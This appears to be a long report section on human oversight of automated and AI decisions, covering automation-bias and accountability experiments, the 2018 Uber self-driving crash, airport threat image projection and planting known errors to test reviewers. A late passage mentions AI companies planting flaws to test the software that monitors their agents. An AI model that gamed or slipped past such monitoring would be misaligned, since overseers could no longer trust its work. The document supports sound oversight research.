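Van de Sande and colleagues recommend scheduling periods with the AI switched off, in routine work or in simulation, and recording doctors' performance with and without it separately. Levartovsky and Kopylov want similar sessions for trainees, who may otherwise never learn to search properly.

The Polish results are a poor basis for this advice. In the later period, the doctors did 648 examinations without AI and 734 with it, so they worked unaided almost half the time. If AI caused the fall, that much ordinary unaided work was not enough to prevent it. Switching the software off may help little without feedback, and an ordinary colonoscopy provides little of it because nobody examines the patient again the same day.

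Recorded examinations with known findings would solve this. The doctor searches the recording without AI, marks what she sees and then gets the answers. With recordings, doctors also don't have to examine patients without the software just to practise, which matters if the software does improve detection.

They would also make measurement easier. To have a good chance of noticing a fall from 28% to 22% in one doctor's routine work, a hospital would need about 800 of her unaided examinations in each period. The Polish doctors averaged about 42 each in the first period and 34 in the second. A hospital can detect a general decline by combining all its doctors' figures, but it still won't know which of them need the practice.

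Doctors who use a language model can practise more simply by writing down their own diagnosis before they open the model's recommendation. A doctor who does this for two patients a day will have about 40 unaided diagnoses after a month, which a colleague can compare with what the patients turned out to have. None of the Lahore trials tested whether writing down a diagnosis first protects doctors from a convincing wrong answer.

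No study has established how often doctors need such practice. In Poland, the fall appeared within about three months of the software being introduced. If routine AI use did cause it, a yearly refresher would come too late to prevent it.

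## Experiments on holding reviewers accountable

Training can teach a reviewer how to check an AI system, but she may still skip the check when she is busy or when the system is usually right. Employers can give her a reason to check by making her accountable. Wilkins (2019), in *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, distinguishes accountability from responsibility. A responsibility is an obligation, such as a duty to verify each benefit payment, while accountability is being ready to explain to someone else what one did and why. A reviewer whose manager never asks about her decisions has responsibility but little accountability.

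In the hiring experiment by Kupfer and colleagues, telling people that they were responsible and would face questions made no measurable difference. Older flight simulator experiments had more encouraging results, at least for students.

### Students in a flight simulation

In 2000, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published an experiment on whether accountability reduces automation bias. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA on related experiments, describes this kind of task. Students used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, as if holding an aircraft on course. They also had to press a button whenever the aircraft passed a marked point on a map or a gauge moved into its red zone. An automated aid announced most of these events and recommended what to do. The students knew that the aid could miss an event or give a wrong instruction, but that their other instruments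 were always right.

One experiment in the NASA report shows how many errors students make when nobody holds them accountable. Half of the 80 students worked without the aid. Out of 100 events, the aid missed six and gave a wrong instruction for another six. Students with the aid overlooked an average of 2.4 of the six events it missed, while students without it overlooked 0.2. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.9 of the six wrong instructions, and only one student followed none. They guessed that the aid was right about 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%, so excessive faith in it doesn't explain their errors. The aid was still worth having, since students with it responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for those without it.

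In the accountability experiment, the researchers told some students that they would have to justify their performance in an interview afterwards. Some had to answer for their overall performance and others for the accuracy of their decisions. Both groups made fewer automation errors than students who weren't held accountable. Accountability for other parts of the job, such as tracking the target or responding quickly, did not have this effect.

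More checking seems to be part of the reason. *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1996), an early summary of the research, reports that students who saw themselves as accountable for how they used the aid were more likely to check it and made fewer errors.

This suggests that employers should choose carefully what they hold reviewers accountable for. A manager who asks only how many cases a reviewer finished today holds her accountable for speed, which is unlikely to make her check more.

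The evidence is thin, however. Wilkins found only two published experiments on holding people accountable when they work with automation. The other was *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid’s Reliability Affect Human Performance*, in which 52 students looked for targets in a simulated combat task with an aid that was right 60% or 80% of the time. Students made more errors with the less reliable aid, unless they were held accountable. Wilkins also notes that such experiments are short, so nobody knows how long the effect lasts. Reviewers may check less carefully once they have sat through the same interview every month for two years.

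### Pilots who felt accountable

Mosier, Skitka and their colleagues also tested professional pilots in simulated flights with a computerised cockpit. In the full results, published in 1998, making pilots accountable had no significant effect on their performance. The researchers then compared pilots by how accountable they said they felt. Those who felt accountable for their performance and for how they used the automation were more likely to double-check it and made fewer errors.

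This second result is a correlation that the researchers found after the fact, so it is much weaker evidence than the student experiment. In that experiment, the researchers decided which students to hold accountable, so they could trace a difference in errors to what they had told the students. Nobody assigned the pilots to feel accountable, and a pilot who is careful by temperament may both feel accountable and check her instruments. If so, making a careless colleague feel more accountable might change nothing. Checking could also lead pilots to report feeling accountable, because a pilot who has just checked everything has good reason to describe herself that way.

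Researchers who look for patterns after a planned comparison has shown nothing are also more likely to find one by chance. If they compare pilots on ten unrelated traits, none of which affects errors, they still have about a 40% chance of finding at least one difference that is significant at the usual 5% level (1 − 0.95¹⁰). *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias* (Burdick, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) reports a link between feeling accountable and making fewer errors in both of the groups studied, which makes pure chance a less likely explanation but doesn't help with the other two problems.

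At least two things could explain why imposed accountability worked on students but not on pilots. Pilots already answer to their airline, the regulator and their passengers, so having to explain themselves to a researcher may have added little. The experiment on pilots may also have been too small to detect a modest effect. If the first explanation is right, a new accountability rule would help less with hospital consultants than with temporary call centre staff, but no experiment has compared such groups directly.

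The pilots' explanations were also unreliable. When they described how they had reached a decision, they tended to "remember" cues they would have expected to see but that had not been there. For example, a pilot who responded to a false fire warning might sincerely recall other signs of a fire. An employer who asks reviewers to explain their decisions therefore needs to compare the explanations with the case file, and should ask soon after the decision.

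### Process and outcome accountability

Under process accountability, a reviewer has to justify how she reached a decision. Under outcome accountability, her employer judges her on whether the decision turned out right. Suppose two officers each approve a benefit payment based on a forged payslip. One compared the payslip with the claimant's tax record and found nothing wrong, while the other made no such check. An employer who looks only at outcomes will treat both officers the same.

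Psychologists have mostly favoured process accountability, which means judging people on how they decide rather than on the outcome. Lerner and Tetlock (1999) reviewed the research in *Accounting for the effects of accountability* and concluded that people think most self-critically when they answer to someone who cares how they decide and has no particular result in mind. Outcome accountability can make people defend decisions they have already made. In one line of research, people accountable for outcomes were more willing to keep putting money into a failing project than people accountable for their reasoning.

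Lerner and Tetlock also warn that thinking harder doesn't always improve a decision. People who are held accountable try to consider more information, some of which may be irrelevant. A recruiter who has to justify a shortlist might give weight to an applicant's hobbies just because they are on the CV.

*Process Versus Outcome Accountability*, a later review, likewise describes the benefits of process accountability but points out that this research has blind spots. One practical danger is that a reviewer learns to produce the right paperwork, for example by writing "checked against payslip" in every file without reading any payslips.

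A ten-month forecasting tournament with more than a thousand participants produced evidence for outcome accountability. Forecasters accountable for accuracy made better predictions than those accountable for how they reasoned, and their lead grew over time. The forecasters accountable for process were better at sharing knowledge that helped others.

The difference between forecasting and reviewing may explain part of this. Forecasters eventually find out whether each prediction was right, so they and their employer can learn a lot from the outcomes. A reviewer's mistakes may never come to light, and when errors are rare, a good record is weak evidence of careful reviewing. If a system is wrong 2% of the time, a reviewer who approves 50 outputs a day without reading them has a 36% chance of making no mistakes on a given day (0.98⁵⁰).

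### Three rules for the same reviewer

Suppose the benefits office from the earlier examples, where 40 of 1,000 proposed payments are wrong, is considering three ways to hold its reviewer accountable. The first penalises her for every proposal she overturns. The second penalises her only for errors she misses. Under the third, the computer picks a random tenth of her cases just after she has decided them, she records her evidence and reasons for those cases, and a colleague compares her record with the file.

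The table shows what each rule rewards. The last row assumes that proper checking catches 80% of the errors and wrongly rejects 1% of the correct proposals.

| Rule | What protects the reviewer | Errors missed (of 40) | Correct proposals rejected (of 960) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty for each overturned proposal | Approving everything | 40 | 0 |
| Penalty for each missed error | Rejecting everything | 0 | 960 |
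| Reasons for a random tenth | Being able to explain any decision | 8 | About 10 |

The first rule leaves the reviewer worse off for correcting a payment, even when she is certain it is wrong. Few managers would announce such a rule, but they can create a mild version by accident if they require a written explanation for rejections but not approvals. In the labelling experiment by Beck and colleagues, having to type in the right figure made people reject fewer AI suggestions.

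Under the second rule, the reviewer risks little by rejecting a proposal she doubts. A manager would notice if she rejected all 1,000 proposals, but probably not if she rejected every one that looked slightly unusual. The office would then have to recalculate many correct payments, and those claimants would wait longer for their money.

The third rule gives her no reason to favor approving or rejecting, as long as it covers both. If she skips one check, there is a 90% chance that the computer won't pick that case, but if she skips 50, the chance that it picks none of them is about 0.5% (0.9⁵⁰). The computer must choose after she has decided, because otherwise she could check the chosen tenth properly and approve the rest without reading them. If recording her reasons takes three minutes per case, the rule takes about five hours per 1,000 cases, compared with 50 hours for recording reasons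 on all of them.

She also needs enough time to check. If she can check only 200 of the 1,000 claims, as in the earlier example, most of the computer's questions will be about claims she had no time to examine. If the office punishes her for admitting this, she will invent reasons instead.

A rule based on outcomes can also work if it covers both kinds of mistake. Let the penalty be *m* for a missed error and *a* for a wrongly rejected proposal. If the reviewer thinks a proposal has a probability *p* of being wrong, rejecting it is better for her when

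*p* × *m* > (1 − *p*) × *a*, or *p* > *a* ÷ (*a* + *m*)

If a missed error does ten times as much harm as a false rejection and the penalties reflect this, a reviewer should reject a proposal once she thinks it has more than about a 9% chance of being wrong. Such penalties reward the behaviour the office wants, but the office can apply them only to cases where it knows the right answer.

### Greek teachers and harsh grades

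A reviewer's sense of accountability may also depend on whom she is correcting. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI’s errors?*, tested this in a preregistered experiment with 1,339 Greek teachers. (Preregistered means that the researchers publicly recorded their plan in advance, which limits the scope for finding patterns after the fact.)

Each teacher saw one student's exercise and a proposed grade of 5 out of 10. A list marked each of the five parts of the answer as correct or incorrect, so the fair grade was easy to work out. For some teachers four parts were correct, so the fair grade was 8 and the proposed grade was too harsh. For others only one part was correct, so the fair grade was 2 and the proposed grade was too lenient. The researchers also randomly varied whether the proposed grade supposedly came from a colleague or from an AI system.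 Teachers then gave their own grade, and the researchers measured how far it was from the fair one.

| Proposed grade | Fair grade | Average distance when the grade came from a colleague | Average distance when it came from AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (too harsh) | 8 | 1.39 points | 1.59 points |
| 5 (too lenient) | 2 | 1.94 points | 1.82 points |

Teachers corrected the harsh grade less when they thought it came from AI. After adjusting for differences between the teachers, Goulas and colleagues estimate that the AI label increased the distance by 0.30 points, or 22%, compared with the colleague's label. The raw averages differ by only 0.20 points, or 14%. The adjustment is reasonable, but the size of the effect is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.1 to 0.5 points.

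For lenient grades, the AI label made no significant difference. The estimate was 0.11 points in the other direction, but the interval ran from −0.63 to 0.41, so the effect could have been as large as the one for harsh grades. In a separate analysis, however, the label's effect differed significantly between harsh and lenient grades.

The proposed grade mattered more than whether it came from a colleague or the AI. When the proposed grade was three points too harsh, teachers corrected on average only about 54% of the error if it was a colleague's and 47% if it was the AI's, even though the correct parts of the answer were marked on the screen. These percentages assume that no teacher moved away from the fair grade or past it.

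After grading, teachers rated the grader's ability, responsibility and other qualities. Goulas and colleagues estimate that perceived ability accounts for about 73% of the AI label's effect on harsh grades and perceived responsibility for about 47%. The two overlap, so the shares add up to more than 100%. In their interpretation, teachers let the AI's harsh grade stand when they saw the AI as competent and accountable for its decision. Cummings, in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, raised a similar concern that military decision aids can weaken their users' sense of responsibility. A teacher who regards the AI as accountable for a grade may feel less need to defend the grade herself, even though the AI can't answer to the student's parents.

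This part of the study is only suggestive. Teachers gave their ratings after grading, so some may have rated the grader more highly to justify leaving its grade alone. On average, teachers also rated the AI as less able than the colleague even when the grade was harsh, though the gap was smaller than for lenient grades. They are therefore unlikely to have deferred to the AI simply because they thought it was the better grader.

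Monash University's *Study finds people more likely to trust AI than humans* emphasises that younger, more educated and technologically confident teachers were the least likely to challenge a harsh AI grade. The label had a significant effect in each of these groups and not among their counterparts. But the differences between the groups are uncertain, so they are a weak basis for choosing who should review AI.

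The teachers did not have to explain their grades to anyone, so the experiment can't show whether making them accountable would have removed the AI label's effect.

### Better checking or defensive agreement

People usually want the approval of those they answer to, as Psych Safety's *Accountability* explains in a summary of the psychologist Philip Tetlock's work. An accountable reviewer can win approval by checking carefully or by reaching the decision her manager wants. The second is defensive agreement, in which she accepts an output because that is easier to defend than rejecting it.

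Lerner and Tetlock's review suggests that a reviewer is more likely to check carefully if she learns, before she forms an opinion, that she will have to explain herself. People who have already decided tend to look for arguments in their own favour. It also helps if she doesn't know which answer the person asking prefers, and if that person cares about accuracy, knows enough to recognise a poor explanation and has a legitimate reason to ask.

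Workplaces often fail to meet the second condition, since most people know what their manager thinks. *Do the Right Thing* describes a simulated meeting in which staff from several advertising agencies assessed an advertisement. Accountability sometimes led them to emphasise information that was acceptable to the people they answered to, even when other information was more accurate. Hall (2015) lists other harms that researchers have linked to accountability, including flawed performance evaluations and increased age stereotyping, both of which would matter in hiring.

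A reviewer is most likely to agree defensively with an AI system when her manager chose it, has promised savings from it and asks questions only about rejections. If she approves a wrong output, she can point out that everyone else relied on the system too, whereas rejecting a correct one leaves her defending her own judgement against the system's. It would help to ask for her reasons before she sees the AI's output, and to send them to someone outside the manager's team who doesn't know whether she agreed with the system. That person could then judge her checking without rewarding her for agreeing.

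## The safety driver in Uber's 2018 crash

People in accountability experiments know that somebody will ask about their work the same day, but a reviewer in a real job may go months without being asked. This happened to the operator of a self-driving test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018. The car belonged to Uber's Advanced Technologies Group, which was developing a system to drive cars on routes mapped in advance. The fullest account of the crash is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a US agency that investigates accidents to find their causes, not to assign blame.

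### What the car and its operator did

The car's automated system steered, accelerated and braked. The operator, Rafaela Vasquez, sat in the driver's seat and had to watch the road and take over in an emergency. Uber required her to keep her hands just above the steering wheel and her foot just above the brake. She also had to record unusual events on a tablet beside the wheel.

At 9:58 pm the car was travelling at about 44 mph when Elaine Herzberg, 49, pushed a bicycle across the road ahead of it, where there was no crosswalk. Vasquez's phone was streaming a television show.

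| Seconds before impact | The system | The operator |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Detects Herzberg and classifies her as a vehicle | Has just looked down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switches between "vehicle" and "other" | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Classifies her as a bicycle, not in the car's path | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Classifies her as "other", partly in the car's lane, and plans to steer around her | Looking down |
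| 1.2 | Classifies her as a bicycle directly ahead and recognises an emergency | Looks up about 1 second before impact |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alarm and plans to slow down gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Hands over control | Turns the wheel |

The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph, and she died at the scene.

The system detected the pedestrian more than five seconds before impact but did not recognize that she was crossing. Each time its classification of her changed, the software discarded her earlier positions and treated her as a new object. It then predicted that she would stay where she was or travel along the next lane. Uber also hadn't designed the system to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

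Once the system detected the emergency, it delayed braking for one second. Uber had built in this delay because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake violently. The delay gave the software time to check the hazard and the operator time to take over, but the system did not alert her when the delay began. After the delay, the system would brake hard only if that could prevent the collision entirely. By then it couldn't, so the car didn't brake hard.

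The car, a Volvo, had its own emergency braking, but Uber had set it to switch off whenever the Uber system was driving. This was because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritise between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's path. Its emergency braking would have avoided her in 17 of them and slowed the car to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, so this is a favourable estimate.

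Uber's design therefore left the most urgent cases to the operator and gave her almost no warning of them. To prevent the crash, she had to notice a hazard that the system hadn't flagged. Missing it was an omission error. She could respond to an alarm, since about 19 minutes before the crash she had taken control three seconds after the system warned her that it was disengaging.

*Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, an article on the Arizona State Law Journal's website, raises the question of whether anyone could respond instantly in her situation. She didn't have to respond instantly, because the board estimated that an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to see Herzberg and start braking in time to stop. That is enough time for someone watching the road, though not a generous margin for someone who has had nothing to do for most of the trip.

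### Training and routine

Uber required applicants to be at least 21 and to have few traffic violations and one to three years' driving experience, depending on their age. Training lasted at least three weeks. Trainees learned the company's rules, the system's limitations and how to take over from it. On a closed course, they practised spotting motorised dummies that moved into the road, including outside crosswalks. They had to pass a written test and a driving test, and then spent a week on public roads with a mentor.

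This was fairly good training. It included something like a capability briefing, and it covered the hazard that Vasquez later missed. The board found that she understood the system and ruled out lack of knowledge as a factor in the crash. The board describes no exercise in which the automated system overlooked a dummy. Such an exercise would have been closer to the practice that helped participants in Berlin. It might have made her watch the road more, but this is a guess.

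After training, the work was repetitive. The route was an 11.2-mile loop, and Vasquez had completed it 73 times with the system driving. Uber's cars had driven it about 50,000 times. The board cites research showing that people are worse at noticing a system's failures when failures are rare. Bruce Landsberg, its vice-chairman, thought the 73 successful trips explained why she felt able to watch a show.

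The length of that evening's drive is a poor explanation for the safety driver's inattention. She had been on duty in the car for only about 45 minutes when it crashed. Her account started streaming at 9:16 pm, about three minutes before the car reached a public road, so her attention didn't simply fade as the trip went on. If complacency explains what she did, it had built up over the previous months.

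### Supervising the supervisor

Uber forbade operators to use phones while driving and told them so in their first week. The penalty was dismissal. But the rule was one item in a booklet, and operators didn't sign it separately.

Each car had a camera facing the operator, so managers could have checked whether operators were watching the road. Uber said that managers looked at random recordings, but it couldn't document how often, and it admitted that they usually reviewed recordings only after someone had reported a possible violation. Between April 2017 and February 2018, they found 18 operators who had broken the phone rule. Uber dismissed nine and gave the other nine more training. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had watched a recording of Vasquez before the crash. Uber had never reprimanded her, and it had given her a performance award for the last quarter of 2017, based on professionalism,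 collaboration and initiative.

The recording of the fatal trip shows that Vasquez spent 34% of the time the car was moving looking down towards the place where she had put her phone. She looked down 23 times in the last three minutes. On the first lap, she had looked down on the same road for 26.5 seconds without a break, long enough for a car to travel about a third of a mile at the speed limit of 45 mph.

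If her earlier trips resembled this one, a few minutes of video would have raised concern. The Tempe centre had 254 operators and 16 supervisors. Watching ten randomly chosen minutes of each operator's driving every week would have taken about 42 hours, or a modest 2 hours and 40 minutes per supervisor. Operators who knew about the checks would also have had a reason to keep their eyes on the road every day.

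Vasquez's account shows why a supervisor needs recordings as well as interviews. She told investigators that her personal phone had been in her purse and that she had been using the tablet just before the crash. The tablet's data showed that she hadn't touched it in the 19 minutes before the crash.

Until the autumn of 2017, every trip had a second operator, who provided some supervision. One operator sat behind the wheel and watched the road while the other sat alongside and recorded events on a laptop. Uber then installed the tablet, which made recording simpler, and gave both jobs to one person to run more cars. Vasquez switched to working alone on 25 October 2017, less than five months before the crash. Other developers, such as General Motors' Cruise, used two people, according to Fortune (2019).

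The change removed a second person watching the road and gave the remaining operator a legitimate reason to look away from it. It probably also removed a social restraint, since few people would watch television at work with a colleague in the next seat. The board made a similar criticism, describing the second operator as a backup and a reminder of the driver's duties.

### The board's verdict and the prosecution

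The board found that the probable cause of the crash was Vasquez's failure to watch the road and the system because she was distracted by her phone. It also found that Uber contributed by assessing safety risks inadequately, overseeing operators ineffectively, and lacking adequate measures against complacency, and it attributed all three failings to a poor safety culture. Uber's self-driving group had no safety division or formal safety plan, and its head of operations also served as safety manager, with no experience in that field. The board listed Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs and Arizona's weak oversight of testing as further contributing factors.

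A commentator on the website Visual Expert found this ranking very surprising, because the board had also accepted research showing that people are bad at monitoring automation. If an employer gives someone a task that people predictably fail at, the failure results partly from how the employer arranged the work. Robert Sumwalt, the board's chairman, came close to this view when he called the collision "the last link of a long chain" of decisions by Uber, as quoted in ISHN's *NTSB report on deadly automated vehicle crash slams Uber for safety lack*.

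The criminal case was against the safety driver alone. In March 2019, eight months before the board adopted its findings, Arizona prosecutors said that Uber was not criminally liable (Insurance Journal, 2019). In 2020, prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide, which carries at least a year in prison, according to the television station KTNV. She pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment in July 2023, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation (Newsday, 2023). The conviction can become a misdemeanour if she completes the probation.

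### Is the blame in the right place?

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) argues that blame for accidents with automated systems tends to fall on the nearest human operator, who may have had little control over the system. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In Elish's analogy, the operator absorbs the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and the people who designed it.

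One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators made the accident worse by shutting off emergency pumps, and early news coverage blamed human error. But the control room had no direct indicator of the water level they needed to know, and managers had ignored weeks of trouble with a clogged filter. Elish doesn't think operators are blamed after every accident. When a radiation machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, the blame went to its software, partly because investigators had months to look into the errors before the public heard of them.

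Elish sees the same risk in the Tempe crash. Within days, the city's police chief told a reporter that Uber was probably not at fault and that the backup driver could face charges. Two months later, a preliminary NTSB report described the software failures and the disabled brakes.

Vasquez broke a clear rule that she knew about, and she could probably have prevented the death by doing her job. She had a clear view of the road, unlike the operators at Three Mile Island, who made honest mistakes with misleading instruments.

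This reply shows only that she deserved some of the blame. She had the most control over the car in the last few seconds, but almost none over how Uber had set up the system. Other people decided to delay braking, switch off the Volvo's emergency braking, remove the second operator and leave the recordings unwatched. Herzberg would probably have lived if the driver had been watching the road or, according to Volvo's figures, if the emergency braking had been on. Elish's argument is strongest here because the death probably required both failures, but the courts punished only the person responsible for one of them.

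Punishing the operator also does little to prevent another crash. The rule against using a phone already carried the penalty of dismissal, but 18 operators had still broken it. Any of them could have been behind the wheel when the system failed to recognise a pedestrian.

### What Uber changed

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash and resumed in December 2018. It made these changes to the operators' work:

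| Area | Changes |
|---|---|
| Training | At least 30 hours of instruction, including distraction, fatigue, both automated systems' limits and communication between operators; annual recertification |
| Supervision | A camera that detects when the driver looks away for several seconds, sounds a chime and sends a report to her supervisor; a phone policy that each operator signs; a separate safety department |
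| Workload | A second operator who records events; no more than four hours in the driver's seat per shift, with a break after two |

The second operator belongs under supervision too, because she also watches the road.

The changes in supervision were probably the most important. Operators had already learned about the phone rule and the system's limitations, so more training addressed a weakness the board hadn't found in Vasquez. The camera would have responded on the first lap, when Vasquez looked down for 26.5 seconds. But it detects only where a driver is looking, and the Berlin experiments showed that people can look at the right thing without taking it in.

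Uber also made the system less dependent on the operator. It kept the Volvo's emergency braking on, removed the one-second delay and allowed hard braking even when a collision was unavoidable. The software now kept an object's earlier positions when it reclassified the object. In Uber's own simulation of the crash, the new software started braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided Herzberg.

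Uber made these changes at the same time, so nobody can tell how much each contributed. It also restricted testing to a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph. This made any crash less dangerous, but it may have made the work even more monotonous, since an operator could pass the same corner up to 100 times in four hours.

### Official guidance after the crash

Pennsylvania published guidance for testing automated cars in July 2018, and members of its task force told the NTSB that the Tempe crash had strongly influenced it. Developers who apply for a permit must describe how they will deal with tired or inattentive operators. To test above 25 mph, they need either a second operator in the front of the car or enhanced training for a single one. The Tempe crash is a reason to prefer the second operator, since lack of training wasn't the problem there. The permit was voluntary, but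 all six developers testing in the state had one by late 2019, and all used two operators.

NHTSA, the federal road safety agency, had only encouraged developers to consider whether it was reasonable to monitor their operators' attention. The board recommended that NHTSA require every developer to submit a safety assessment and check whether the plans in it included adequate monitoring of operators. It also asked Arizona to approve such plans before allowing tests. When the board published its findings, Arizona had not changed its rules since the crash, and another developer could still legally test there as Uber had, with a single operator whose attention nobody monitored.

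## Airport X-ray screening and testing reviewers with planted items

Airports directly measure how well baggage screeners notice threats. Their software adds images of guns and bombs to the X-rays of ordinary bags and records how many each screener finds. These images are planted items, meaning cases with a known answer that an employer mixes into real work. The camera in Uber's test car, by comparison, could show where the operator was looking but not whether she would notice a pedestrian.

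### How threat image projection works

Airports call the method threat image projection, or TIP. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, describe a common version:

1. The software picks an X-ray image of a weapon or bomb from a library and chooses a position and angle for it inside the X-ray of a passenger's bag.
2. It merges the two images, matching their colour and brightness, so that the screener sees a single picture.
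3. The screener decides whether the bag contains a threat. The system then reveals that the threat was fictional and whether she found it.
4. The system adds the result to her record. Her hit rate is the share of planted threats she has found, which is her detection rate on planted items.

A gun inserted by threat image projection (TIP) exists only on the screen, so missing it can't hurt anyone. TIP also gives screeners feedback that the job itself doesn't, since they may work for years without seeing a real bomb.

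The results affect what screeners are allowed to do. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2016), an audit by the US Congress's watchdog, describes the American rules. New screeners must complete at least 40 hours of classroom training and 60 hours of on-the-job training, then pass an exam. Managers review each screener's TIP results every month, and anyone below a secret target must take extra training. Screeners also take certification tests every year, including one on X-ray images, and can lose their jobs if they fail any part two or three times. Screeners who go 15 days in a row without screening need retraining, even if their results are good.

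According to Riz à Porta and colleagues, many EU airports stop screeners whose hit rate is too low from working until they have had more training and passed an X-ray test. Under EU aviation rules, whether a screener can keep working therefore depends on how many threats she catches. Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act contain no such requirement.

### Why people miss rare targets

In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked people to look for a tool among overlapping, semi-transparent photographs of objects. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% of the pictures did. They also took less time to decide that a picture had no tool when tools were rare.

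*Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* summarises two explanations for why people miss more targets when targets are rare. They look at fewer of the objects in each picture, and they want stronger evidence before they report a target. This also makes them raise fewer false alarms.

People also miss kinds of target that are very rare. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a baggage-screening game in which players looked for 78 illegal items, 30 of which appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Players found these 27% of the time, compared with 92% for items that appeared more than 1% of the time. A reviewer of benefit claims who sees a wrong currency every week may therefore be good at spotting it and still miss an error that comes up once a year.

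Some of these misses may be easy to prevent. *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007) found that many misses of rare targets are hasty responses that people correct if given the chance. An office could test this with little effort by letting reviewers withdraw an approval within a few minutes of giving it.

How often threats appear also affects professional screeners. Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues tested people who had just completed their training in *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners* (2013). According to Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect*, the screeners searched five sets of bags for guns, knives and bombs, and threats were rare in every set except the fourth. The screeners did better in the fourth set and were still doing better in the fifth, when threats were rare again. Practice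 may explain some of the improvement, because the set with many threats came late in the test.

This suggests that planted threats could improve detection as well as measure it, because they make threats more common. But they may also increase false alarms. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes earlier experiments in which Wolfe's group tried seven remedies for missed rare targets, including making people slow down and having two people search together. The only one that helped was bursts of searches in which targets were common, with feedback, and it also increased false alarms.

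A false alarm at an airport usually means a few minutes spent searching a bag, but in a benefits office it may turn a correct payment into a wrong one. In the earlier example of a system that is wrong 2% of the time, the useful reviewer left about 18 wrong results per 1,000. If planted errors raised her detection rate from 60% to 75% but also raised her false rejection rate from 1% to 2%, she would leave about 25, more than the 20 there would be with no reviewer.

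Planted items are therefore easier to justify for measuring reviewers than for improving them. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* also supports this, since planting known cases among mammograms gave no better sensitivity than having two people read each image.

### What a hit rate means

Screeners at the European airport that Riz à Porta and colleagues studied found 88% of the planted threats. They probably find a smaller share of real ones, because some planted threats look fake. When 51 screeners rated 600 TIP images, they judged about a third of them unrealistic. In some, the threat seemed to pass through another object, such as the heel of a shoe. In others, it was somewhere no terrorist would put it, such as on top of a small purse. The screeners judged 8% of the images of bags and suitcases unrealistic, compared with 65% of those where the software had placed the threat among loose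 items in a tray.

The hit rate is still useful for comparing screeners, since those who do well on TIP also tend to do well on a certification test, but it is less useful for estimating how many real bombs would get through.

American airports had a similar problem with covert tests, in which someone tries to carry a prohibited item through the checkpoint. In 2015, the authorities hired a contractor to repeat these tests at 40 airports. Screeners did worse than they had when local staff ran the tests, and officials suspected that the local tests hadn't stayed secret. GAO found that many airports struggled to find testers whom the screeners wouldn't recognise.

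*Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* also cites a miss rate of up to 95% for baggage screeners. This figure appears to come from a different set of covert tests in 2015, in which testers hid items on their bodies. If so, it doesn't show how often screeners miss items in X-rays of bags.

Testing can also stop without anyone deciding to stop it. Nearly 14% of American airports reported no TIP results in fiscal year 2013. Some had switched TIP off for long periods because it didn't work with the software on their new X-ray machines. An office that tests the people reviewing its AI system could easily have the same problem whenever the provider updates the system.

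### Planting wrong outputs for AI reviewers

Reviewers often don't know how well they catch errors, so asking them would be cheaper than testing them with planted items but less reliable. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people did programming tasks with an AI agent whose work sometimes contained defects that caused no visible failure. Participants were often highly confident even when they missed these defects.

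Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, propose planting flaws in the work of the AI agents that AI companies use internally. As precedents, they cite TIP and the requirement that American clinical laboratories process samples with known but undisclosed results alongside patients' samples. AI companies have used planted flaws to test the software that monitors their agents, but Pistillo and colleagues report that nobody has published a comparable test of the people who review what the software flags. *Human review*, by the UK's data protection regulator (ICO), lists a similar option for AI decisions in general, called "mystery shopping", in which reviewers receive deliberately misleading information.

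Neither source gives a full procedure, but the benefits office from the earlier examples could adapt the airports' method. Its best source of planted errors is the system's own past mistakes, found through appeals and audits. These are realistic but include only mistakes that someone noticed, so the office should also create some errors itself, for example by recalculating a correct proposal as if a Polish payslip were in euros. Two experienced colleagues should agree that each planted proposal is wrong and that the file contains the evidence, so that a reviewer who does her job properly doesn't fail the test.

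Planted errors need to be realistic, or reviewers may recognize them as tests. A proposed payment of €90,000 a month is as obvious as a gun on top of a purse in an X-ray image. Smaller details, such as an old date or a claim number out of sequence, can also give a test away. The office could check for this by showing a few reviewers a mixture of real and planted errors and asking which are planted. If they do no better than chance, the planted errors are realistic enough.

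To keep planted claims from taking effect, the office can assign each one to a fictional claimant whose number the payment software refuses to pay, whatever the reviewer decides. It should check that this works before the first test and after every update. If the office alters a real person's claim instead, it has to block the altered version and make sure that someone promptly decides the real one. Outputs that take effect immediately, such as a dose from an insulin pump, still need the separate test environment that Spain's AI supervisory agency recommends.

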